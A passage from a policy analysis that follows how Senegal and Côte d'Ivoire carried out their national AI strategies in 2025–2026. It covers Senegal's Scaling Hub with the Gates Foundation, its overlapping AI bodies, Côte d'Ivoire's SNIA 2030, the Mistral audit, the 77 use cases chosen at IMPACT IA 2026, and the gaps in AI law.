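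A few weeks later Senegal presented its "AI Factory" in Tokyo, at a meeting of countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. According to Bassene, in *New Deal Technologique*, the delegation promoted "sovereign and responsible" AI. The AI Factory is meant to support start-ups, researchers, companies and public bodies. The allAfrica article describes the presentation of a project, although its headline announced a "launch".

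### September 2026: a new rule for projects

On 8 September Prime Minister Ahmadou Al Aminou Lo gave his general policy statement, in which he made the sovereign cloud and AI the two main priorities of the New Deal. He also said the government should not carry out a project until the studies are complete, the funding is secure and its impact has been demonstrated. This rule affects Diouf's whole programme. Projects will first enter a "project bank", and the government will publish a table of them in several languages.

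Lo said he would rather announce fifteen projects and deliver twelve than announce fifty and deliver six. Six out of fifty is 12%, the same completion rate that the New Deal gives for the old plan's projects, though he may not have had that figure in mind.

The rule is sensible, and Ba's criteria are better than counting launches: whether services are available, whether people use them, and whether they cut delays and costs. But impact is hard to demonstrate before a project exists, particularly for AI, where a small trial is often the only way to find out. If officials apply the rule literally, they could block the trials that would provide the evidence. Lo also promised an "accelerated strategy" for using AI in individual sectors, but gave no detailed timetable. It could become the missing revision of the 2023 strategy or a separate document alongside it.

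On 21 and 22 September, Diouf's ministry held a workshop to validate a national blueprint for using data. Smart Africa and the German agency GIZ had supported the work since June, with Kenya and Lesotho as the other pilot countries. The blueprint's aims include new services based on data and AI. Koussa (2026), in *Données et IA*, reports that the ministry would use participants' comments to refine the blueprint before finalising it. Senegal was therefore still planning how to use its data, with some of the same partners, more than three years after Thiam began work on the data strategy.

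### The AI Scaling Hub

The government and the Gates Foundation launched the Senegal AI Scaling Hub in Dakar on 29 October, a date that Xalima's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) confirms. The hub is meant to take AI from experiments to large-scale use in sectors including health and agriculture. Ba's *Sénégal et Fondation Gates lancent à Dakar un hub pour déployer l'IA* (2026) reports that it should bring together researchers, start-ups, companies and students to work on systems designed in Senegal.

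The hub's budget is not public. Faye and Bill Gates agreed a partnership of more than 10 million dollars in New York on 24 September 2025, but it also covers a universal digital identity and a delivery unit to oversee the state's digital projects. The Gates Foundation had pledged up to 7.5 million dollars over three years for a similar hub in Rwanda while Senegal's was still under discussion, according to The New Times' *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub*. Senegal's hub probably has less, since the same amount would leave little for the other two parts of the partnership. The whole partnership equals about half a percent of the New Deal's estimated cost.

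It is also unclear who will run the hub. Boubacar Roger Thiam, the ministry's director for the digital economy and partnerships, described it as a framework for coordinating knowledge, effort and resources. He encouraged people of all ages to sign up for training, and warned that the new jobs would not necessarily be "glamorous". Gabi Adotevi, a programme officer, expected the agreement's effects to appear gradually over the next few years.

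The launch came seven weeks after Lo announced his rule. The hub has at least some funding, but Ba's account mentions neither a completed study nor an expected number of patients or farmers. Officials might reply that the rule should apply to the projects the hub will select.

Senegal has now announced AI bodies under two presidents, and their tasks overlap.

| Body | Plan | Task | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
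| National AI institute | 2023 strategy | Research and training | Planned |
| Cluster Sénégal IA | 2023 strategy | Bring AI organisations together | Due by end of 2025 |
| AI governance body and ethics committee | 2023 strategy | Oversight and ethics | Planned |
| Central structure for cybersecurity and AI | New Deal, 2025 | Pool resources in both fields | Planned |
| Senegal AI Factory | New Deal, Sénégal Digital Factory programme | Support start-ups, researchers and public bodies | Presented in Tokyo, summer 2026 |
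| National AI centre | New Deal, Sénégal Digital Factory programme | Help start-ups get "from idea to product" | Planned in September 2026 |
| Senegal AI Scaling Hub | New Deal, with the Gates Foundation | Put AI into large-scale use | Launched on 29 October 2026 |

The national AI centre and the AI Factory may be the same project, since both belong to the Sénégal Digital Factory programme and would serve start-ups and researchers.

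### Thiam, Sall and Diouf on AI

For Thiam, sovereignty was mainly about where data goes and who makes the rules. In July 2023 he said that Senegal needed to decide how to process data within the country and how to regulate its use (Njoya, *Senegal Set to Adopt a National Strategy for Data*, 2023). He was talking about data, but his remark fits the emphasis on trust in his ministry's AI strategy. The data strategy went further and proposed regulating the data that large American technology companies hold on Senegalese people.

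At the New Deal's launch, Sall said that Senegal should create its own AI systems, adapted to its needs, and stop merely consuming technology from elsewhere, Socialnetlink reported. President Faye was more combative, saying that the country no longer wanted to follow but to lead. He also described control of infrastructure and data as a matter of national security. The New Deal's target is to host all sensitive data in Senegal by 2034.

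Under Diouf, the ministry has put more weight on security. In September it warned that growing dependence on digital technology exposes Senegal to terrorism, espionage and hacking. It cited the July 2023 attack on eCitizen, the Kenyan platform for more than 5,000 public services, which also disrupted mobile payments, electricity purchases and railway ticketing. According to allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026), a press agency report of 9 September, the ministry now treats network protection as a national security issue rather than a merely technical one. The change is one of degree, since Sall had called in May for networks that could withstand security, climate and technical risks.

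The three also approach inclusion differently. Thiam's strategy included an orientation called "AI is everyone's business", and his director Aïssatou Jeanne Ndiaye hoped that machine translation would help people whose mother tongue is not the language of government. Sall's plan includes AI tutors for schools, teaching in local languages, and public services with chatbots and voice support. Diouf's best-known statements are about inclusion between countries, a subject suited to diplomatic conferences but less useful to people in villages without a connection.

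None of the three has said much in public about people whom an AI system treats wrongly. The New Deal's promise of transparency and ethical rules comes closest to addressing this, but Sall did not turn it into law before he left.

Diouf's dealings with foreign companies will test what he means by sovereignty. In November he met a delegation from Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, to discuss cloud infrastructure for the Youth Olympic Games in Dakar, according to AfriqueITNews' *Le Sénégal se tourne vers Alibaba pour sécuriser l'héritage technologique des JOJ* (2026). This is consistent with the policy of hosting sensitive state data at home, because a sports event can use other systems. The New Deal also encourages foreign technology companies to set up in Senegal. But it aims to reduce dependence on foreign technology too, and a temporary arrangement for the Games could easily become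 permanent.

### What other ministries control

The data strategy makes the higher education ministry and its agency CINERI responsible for the national supercomputer, Taouey. The agriculture, education and health ministries are responsible for the data in their fields. Aïssatou Jeanne Ndiaye said that for AI in urban transport, her ministry would need the transport ministry's interest and support.

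Since June, Diouf has also shared his predecessor's portfolio with Bakary Sarr, the communication minister. The New Deal promises a legal framework for online media and protection for content creators. Rules on AI-generated images, sound and video in the media would probably fall to Sarr, while Diouf would remain responsible for the technology, so a convincing fake video of a politician would concern both ministers.

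### Are the plans ahead of the infrastructure?

The most common criticism of Senegal's policy is that it assumes computers, connections and money the country doesn't yet have. Camara argued in Socialnetlink that AI was impossible without good connectivity and somewhere to store sensitive data, and called for a supercomputer that works "at all times". In the same issue, Isidore Diouf, head of the state digital company Sénégal Numérique, said Senegal must invest massively in AI, and Seydina Ndiaye, a university lecturer and AI specialist, argued that Africa must master AI and adapt it to its own realities. That is difficult without the necessary computers. More than a year later, allAfrica listed computing power, reliable electricity and trained engineers among the AI Factory's remaining needs.

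When the ministry faced similar doubts under President Macky Sall, Aïssatou Jeanne Ndiaye rejected them. She told SenePlus that Senegal was not behind on AI, since it had skills, young people and data, and lacked only collaboration and funding. She considered the infrastructure problem solved and said the real difficulty was getting institutions to give up some of their power and work together.

She was probably right about coordination, which Sall's ministry later named as a cause of the old plan's failure, but she was too confident about infrastructure. Her own ministry's data strategy still listed getting the supercomputer into operation as a task. The French embassy later funded Go Taouey, a project to speed this up by running health and environmental research on the machine and opening it to start-ups. Faye's government then promised more data centres and supercomputers in the New Deal,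 which suggests that infrastructure was still a problem.

Senegal has made some progress since then. Its August paper for the ITU describes SENEGAL-AI, a secure shared service that gives several organisations access to large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. A laboratory at Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar developed it, and it relies on Taouey. This is the most concrete evidence so far against the claim that Senegal has strategies but no machines. The service's importance will depend on how many people it can serve at once and how well it handles Wolof and other national languages, and the abstract covers neither.

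## Côte d'Ivoire: the 2030 strategy and the move to carry it out

Côte d'Ivoire finished its AI strategy about two years after Benin adopted one, and in 2026 it was still deciding what to build first. The government has held two national AI conferences, chosen 77 use cases and signed a partnership with the French AI company Mistral. Most of the new bodies and rules in the strategy do not seem to exist yet.

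### Drafted in 2024, handed over in 2025

Ibrahim Kalil Konaté's ministry handed the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (SNIA 2030) to Prime Minister Robert Beugré Mambé on 13 March 2025, after eight months of preparation, according to *Côte d'Ivoire Unveils AI and Data Governance Strategy* (Njoya, 2025). International records date the strategy too early. Digital Watch's *Côte d'Ivoire's national strategy for AI* (2024) puts it in August 2024, and the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) gives 2024 as the year of publication. Preparation would have begun around July 2024, so the August date is closer to the start of the drafting than to the end. The Government of Côte d'Ivoire's *La transformation digitale en marche* (2024), a special issue on digital policy from October 2024, lists the ministry's main laws, decrees and projects for the year, but not the AI strategy.

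The ministry probably put the text online on 14 March 2025, the day after the handover. *Advancing Rights-Based AI Strategy in Côte d'Ivoire* (Suleiman and Sene, 2025) cites a copy whose file name appears to contain a time stamp for that date.

The date of formal adoption is less certain. Njoya (2025) says in *Côte d'Ivoire Signs Key AI Agreements to Drive Local Innovation* that the government adopted the strategy in March. The state news agency, Agence Ivoirienne de Presse, gives only the year 2025 in *Françoise Remarck advocates artificial intelligence for the "discoverability" of French-language content* (2026), and the OECD's *AI initiatives from Côte d'Ivoire* lists 2025 as the start year. None of these sources mentions a decision by the Council of Ministers. The extracts from the Council meetings of 9 and 23 April in the Government of Côte d'Ivoire's *Bulletin d'informations du Gouvernement*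 (2025) do not include the strategy either, although the same issue announces that the strategy's first phase is about to begin. The government may have treated the handover as adoption.

The World Bank supported the drafting of the AI strategy through a wider project to speed up digitalisation, according to *Côte d'Ivoire Unveils National Data Governance & AI Strategies* (2025). The ministry planned the project for five years at 132 billion CFA francs (201 million euros), then extended it. The share spent on the AI strategy is not public. The project also produced a separate data governance strategy, which runs to 2030 as well.

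### Investment, inclusion and governance

One of the strategy's three pillars, investment, deals with shortages of computing power, good data and trained people. The ministry planned national data centres, supercomputing, computing clusters shared by several organisations, and better rural broadband. It also proposed funding for AI start-ups and tax incentives for research.

Under the inclusion pillar, AI would spread through five sectors: agriculture and food security, health, education and research, public services, and arts and culture. Examples include climate forecasts for farmers, AI-assisted diagnosis and personalised lessons. The ministry also wanted to narrow the gap between cities and the countryside.

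The governance pillar includes a dedicated AI law, audits of algorithms and a right to contest automated decisions. It would matter most to people whom an AI system treats unfairly. Several new bodies and tools would support the three pillars.

| Planned body or tool | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| National Committee for AI and Data Governance | Oversee projects that test AI's effects in agriculture, health and education | Njoya |
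| National AI Agency | Lead the strategy's implementation | OECD |
| National AI Council | Support the agency, with members from different sectors | OECD |
| National data authority | Part of the governance pillar; detailed powers not public | OECD |
| AI hub | House a start-up incubator and a training centre | Njoya |
| "Safe AI" label | Certify AI systems | Njoya; OECD |

The committee and the council may be the same body under two names. A National Digitalisation Committee has also been under the prime minister's authority since September 2022, so a third coordinating body might add little. Djibril Ouattara, Konaté's successor, does not seem to have set up the agency, the council or the data authority. The government can create an agency when it wants to. The cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, existed only as a bill on the ministry's list for 2024, but it had a deputy director general by June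 2026.

Njoya describes the "Safe AI" label as a way to establish a legal and ethical framework for AI products. A label cannot do that alone, because a company can ignore it unless a law or public contract requires it. The published descriptions do not include who would award the label or what tests a system would have to pass. It is unclear whether the label would apply to an AI model or to the finished product, such as a diagnostic tool built on that model. There is no sign that anyone has received it.

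### A ranking to improve, but no budget

The ministry did not disclose the strategy's cost in March 2025. Eighteen months later Mambé was still asking for a national roadmap with a budget, so the government probably had no usable costing. Other digital projects may pay for some of the strategy's foundations. By October 2024 the ministry had laid the first stone of a 60-million-dollar data centre and ratified the funding for a five-year, 49-billion-franc (75-million-euro) project on online administration. Neither project has a published allocation for AI.

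Côte d'Ivoire's main target is to become a regional leader in AI by 2030. Stéphane Kounandi Coulibaly, the ministry's director for innovation, described this as becoming the "Elephant of Africa" in AI. The strategy's starting point is the country's rank of 138th out of 193 countries in the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index, a British index that the government's bulletin mistook for a French ranking of AI use. The published summaries set no target rank, so any later improvement will be hard to judge. The country probably still ranks outside the top hundred.

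Coulibaly announced in April 2025 that the ministry would carry out the strategy in six phases, and that agriculture, health and education would be the first sectors to receive AI systems. The first phase was to start immediately and last six months. It should have ended around October 2025, but the ministry does not seem to have published its results.

### Konaté: AI within a larger digital programme

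Konaté left few detailed statements on AI. His foreword to the October 2024 special issue does not mention it, although his ministry was already drafting the strategy. He wrote about networks, online services, digital skills and cybersecurity, and argued that digitising the administration could bring in 2,000 to 3,500 billion francs (3.0 to 5.3 billion euros). The ministry's list of priorities, further on in the issue, includes spreading the use of AI. Konaté seems to have considered AI one part of modernising the state, and a fairly small one until the strategy was ready.

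His main public event on AI was the first national conference, in Abidjan on 19 May 2025, where the ministry signed three memorandums of understanding:

- CEDITECH, a centre of excellence for digital technologies, would develop training suited to the Ivorian market and support digital entrepreneurs.
- Amini, a start-up that applies AI to environmental data, would help to strengthen digital sovereignty and "inclusive" innovation.
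- TBI, a local hardware distributor, would train public employees to use AI tools.

The agreement with TBI is the easiest to check, because the ministry could count the trainees and ask whether they still use the tools. The Amini agreement is the vaguest. A memorandum of understanding usually records an intention to cooperate without committing money. Njoya gives no budget or timetable for any of the three agreements, and their results are not public.

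Work on local languages had also begun by the time Konaté left. CIO Mag's *YIRI, l'incarnation de la stratégie ivoirienne de l'IA* (2026) identifies the lack of language data as a critical gap between the country's ambitions and its means. The YIRI project aims to address this gap and involves training 2,000 young people. It encrypts its data and keeps it in Côte d'Ivoire or under Ivorian jurisdiction. In June 2026 the culture minister, Françoise Remarck, also called for language models that include local languages and for better cultural data.

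### Ouattara and Mistral

On 8 June 2026, about four months after he took office, Ouattara announced two AI partnerships, which he planned to sign at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris later that month. One was with Mistral, and the other was with a school that Financial Afrik's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls "Event City", which may be a mishearing of aivancity, a French school for AI and data science. Ouattara wanted the partners to help Ivorians define what they want from AI, and to offer courses for school leavers, students and employees.

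The ministry announced on 1 September that it had signed with Mistral. Either the signing was delayed or the ministry waited more than two months to publicise it. It is not clear what happened to the agreement with the school.

Barro (2026), in *Signature d'un partenariat pour mettre l'IA au service des populations*, reports that the partnership begins with a study in which Mistral is to map the country's AI organisations, assess its data and infrastructure, and rank possible uses in administration, health, education and agriculture. The study should lead to a roadmap for deploying AI systems. The announcement did not include a price or a completion date.

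Mistral's advice is useful because the company knows what its technology can do. But it also sells AI models, and it will now help decide which uses deserve priority and what infrastructure they need. The government would be wise to ask an expert with no AI products or services to sell to check the recommendations.

### The 77 use cases

The second national conference, IMPACT IA 2026, took place in Abidjan from 9 to 11 September on the theme of moving "from vision to use cases". Mambé asked participants to choose a portfolio of priority projects, work out what each would need to succeed, draft a costed roadmap and keep companies and researchers involved. Ouattara announced "the time of execution, monitoring and measurable results", according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement appelle à faire de l'IA un levier de transformation nationale* (2026).

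Officials, companies, researchers and technical partners settled on 77 priority use cases after three days. allAfrica's *Impact IA 2026* (2026) lists their main fields as public administration, agriculture, health, education and services for the population. The first projects should make public services easier to reach, make better use of health data, improve teaching tools, and help farmers decide what to produce and how to sell it.

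It is not clear how the conference chose its 77 use cases. The ministry had expected about 200 decision-makers, and those who came discussed possible applications, but the published accounts don't include a scoring system, the number of use cases per sector or a ranking. That many projects can hardly all be urgent. Ivorians would learn more about what the government intends to do from a short list of five, each with a responsible ministry, a source of data and a measure of success. The conference chose its list ten days after the ministry announced Mistral's audit, which is supposed to rank use cases in almost the same fields. The audit may shorten the list, or it may repeat the conference's work.

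The participants also signed a pact to cooperate on AI. It covers public institutions, companies, research centres and technology suppliers, but there is no report that any of them promised money, staff or data. Ouattara separately urged companies to invest in AI and train their employees.

At the close, he promised another meeting within three weeks, by about 2 October, to approve a roadmap for carrying out the projects. Neither the meeting nor the roadmap seems to have been made public by 6 December, so the 77 use cases still appear to have no public implementation plan. The ministry may have met in private or decided to wait for Mistral's audit.

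### The acceleration plan for 2026–2028

Ouattara also presented an acceleration plan for 2026–2028 at the conference. Alwihda Info's *Transition numérique, les sept piliers du Plan d'accélération 2026-2028 dévoilés* (2026) reports the plan's seven pillars as new, but Ouattara had already described a seven-pillar strategy with 40 projects at a conference on digital law on 25 and 26 June. That strategy appears to be the same plan, which the ministry also calls its digital roadmap.

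AI is one of the plan's seven pillars, but most of what Ouattara said about the plan in June concerned connectivity, according to *Des technologies qui vont plus vite que le droit* (Debailly, 2026). He wants 5G in towns of more than 25,000 people, smartphone penetration to rise from 40% to 80% by the end of 2027, and a more resilient internet after the undersea cable cuts of March 2024. These goals are more precise than any target he has given for AI. They also matter for AI, because an AI service for farmers will reach few of them without phones and a connection.

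The plan does raise AI's status by making it one of seven pillars. The previous digital strategy, for 2021–2025, also had seven, but AI was not among them. The ministry says the Mistral partnership supports this pillar. The ministry also links the plan to the national development plan for 2026–2030, which should help Ouattara when he asks for money, though the amount for AI is still unknown.

### Training the decision-makers

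On 26 November Ouattara gathered the heads of the main digital organisations in Abidjan for a day of AI training. It was part of the national programme for more than 3,830 decision-makers and elected officials, which the government hopes will help modernise the administration and make the economy more competitive, according to KOACI.

The programme could be useful. If the government drafts the AI law in its strategy, elected officials will have to vote on it, and senior officials will have to decide which systems to buy. A good course would teach them to ask how often a system makes mistakes and who is responsible when it does. Starting with digital leaders is convenient, but they probably need the introduction less than a mayor or a hospital director. Attendance will also be a poor measure of whether participants' decisions improve.

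### Sovereignty without self-sufficiency

Sovereign AI has become an official ambition under Ouattara. FratMat's *La Côte d'Ivoire ambitionne de bâtir une intelligence artificielle souveraine* (2026) covered the June law conference, which Konaté also attended as trade minister. At the close of the September conference, Ouattara said a country is sovereign if it can understand, master, control and develop the technologies it uses, even if it is not self-sufficient.

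On that basis he argued that working with Mistral does not affect Côte d'Ivoire's sovereignty. His definition is sensible for a country that cannot build every part of an AI system itself, but it is demanding. It would require Ivorian engineers to be able to modify the systems, and the state to keep control of its data and be free to change supplier. The terms of the Mistral agreement are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it meets those conditions. Ouattara also expects the country to create language models for Ivorian administration, business and culture, which would be a clearer sign of mastery than a study by a foreign company.

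At the law conference he warned that Côte d'Ivoire must seize the opportunity AI offers or face "regression" and a lack of competitiveness. By September he considered the debate about whether to adopt AI to be over. He favours quick experiments and continuous improvement, an approach better suited to a chatbot that tells people office hours than to a system that helps diagnose patients.

### An appeal to the neighbours

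On 6 July Ouattara took part in the same Geneva dialogue on AI governance as Senegal's Samba Diouf. He asked West African countries to pool their projects and investment, build shared infrastructure and harmonise their laws. *La Côte d'Ivoire appelle à la coopération régionale pour une IA adaptée* (Barro, 2026) reports that he also proposed supranational rules and a regional AI school. The aim was AI suited to local needs in health, education and food security.

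The economic case for cooperation between countries is strong. Several countries can share the cost of a supercomputer, and recordings of a language spoken on both sides of a border are useful in both countries. Common rules would also spare small companies from satisfying a different regulator in each market.

The difficulty is deciding who hosts the machines and the school. Less than two weeks earlier, Ouattara had said that Côte d'Ivoire wanted to be West Africa's digital leader, and Xinhua's *La Côte d'Ivoire entend contribuer activement à la gouvernance mondiale* (2026) repeats the country's ambition to become an African hub for AI innovation by 2030. Its neighbours have similar plans and may not want to pay for an Ivorian hub. Supranational rules could also take years, since the Cotonou Declaration allows until 2030 for harmonised frameworks. A national law might protect Ivorians sooner.

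### The law so far

Côte d'Ivoire does not appear to have a binding law specifically on AI. Its general laws still apply to AI systems, including the 2013 laws on personal data, cybercrime and electronic transactions and the 2016 laws on consumer rights and intellectual property. Suleiman and Sene argue that all five need updating. They place the data protection law among eight in Africa that do not appear to regulate automated processing at all. If they are right, someone denied a loan or benefit by an algorithm may have little legal basis to contest the decision until parliament enacts the right to do so.

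The brief's legal review calls the 2013 cybercrime law outdated, but the brief elsewhere mentions a 2023 cybercrime law and does not explain how the two laws relate.

ANSSI's deputy director general told the June conference that officials were preparing draft decrees and changes to existing texts. Debailly's article also attributes to him the point that technology moves faster than the law, although its headline links the idea with Ouattara. He did not say how many of the texts would cover AI, and there is no sign of a bill for the strategy's AI law. Decrees would be quicker, but parliament would probably have to approve any new rights or offences.

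### Outside assessments

Nobody has published an independent evaluation of the strategy's results. As of April 2026, Côte d'Ivoire's contact person had reported in the OECD entry that no evaluation had taken place. The strategy is supposed to have indicators, regular reports, a digital dashboard and external evaluations.

The brief by Suleiman and Sene is the most detailed criticism, but it assesses the text of the strategy and dates from a month after the handover. It came out of a meeting that Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights organisation, held in Abidjan on 16 April 2025. The more than 30 participants included human rights defenders, technologists, disability and women's groups, and policymakers.

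The brief mainly criticises the strategy for endorsing ethical principles and human rights without explaining how anyone would apply or monitor them. It calls for mandatory risk assessments before public bodies or companies deploy AI, and for more attention to freedom of expression and discrimination. It also criticises the lack of dates for new laws, pilot projects and training, without which nobody can tell whether the ministry is late. Some of the criticism seems too harsh. The brief says the strategy neglects women and vulnerable groups and lacks institutions to oversee AI. The OECD entry, however, includes aims for both groups, an agency and a council, although these may be too general to satisfy campaigners.

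The complaint about milestones has proved more accurate. Ouattara did set one short deadline, for the roadmap in October, but the ministry seems to have missed it.
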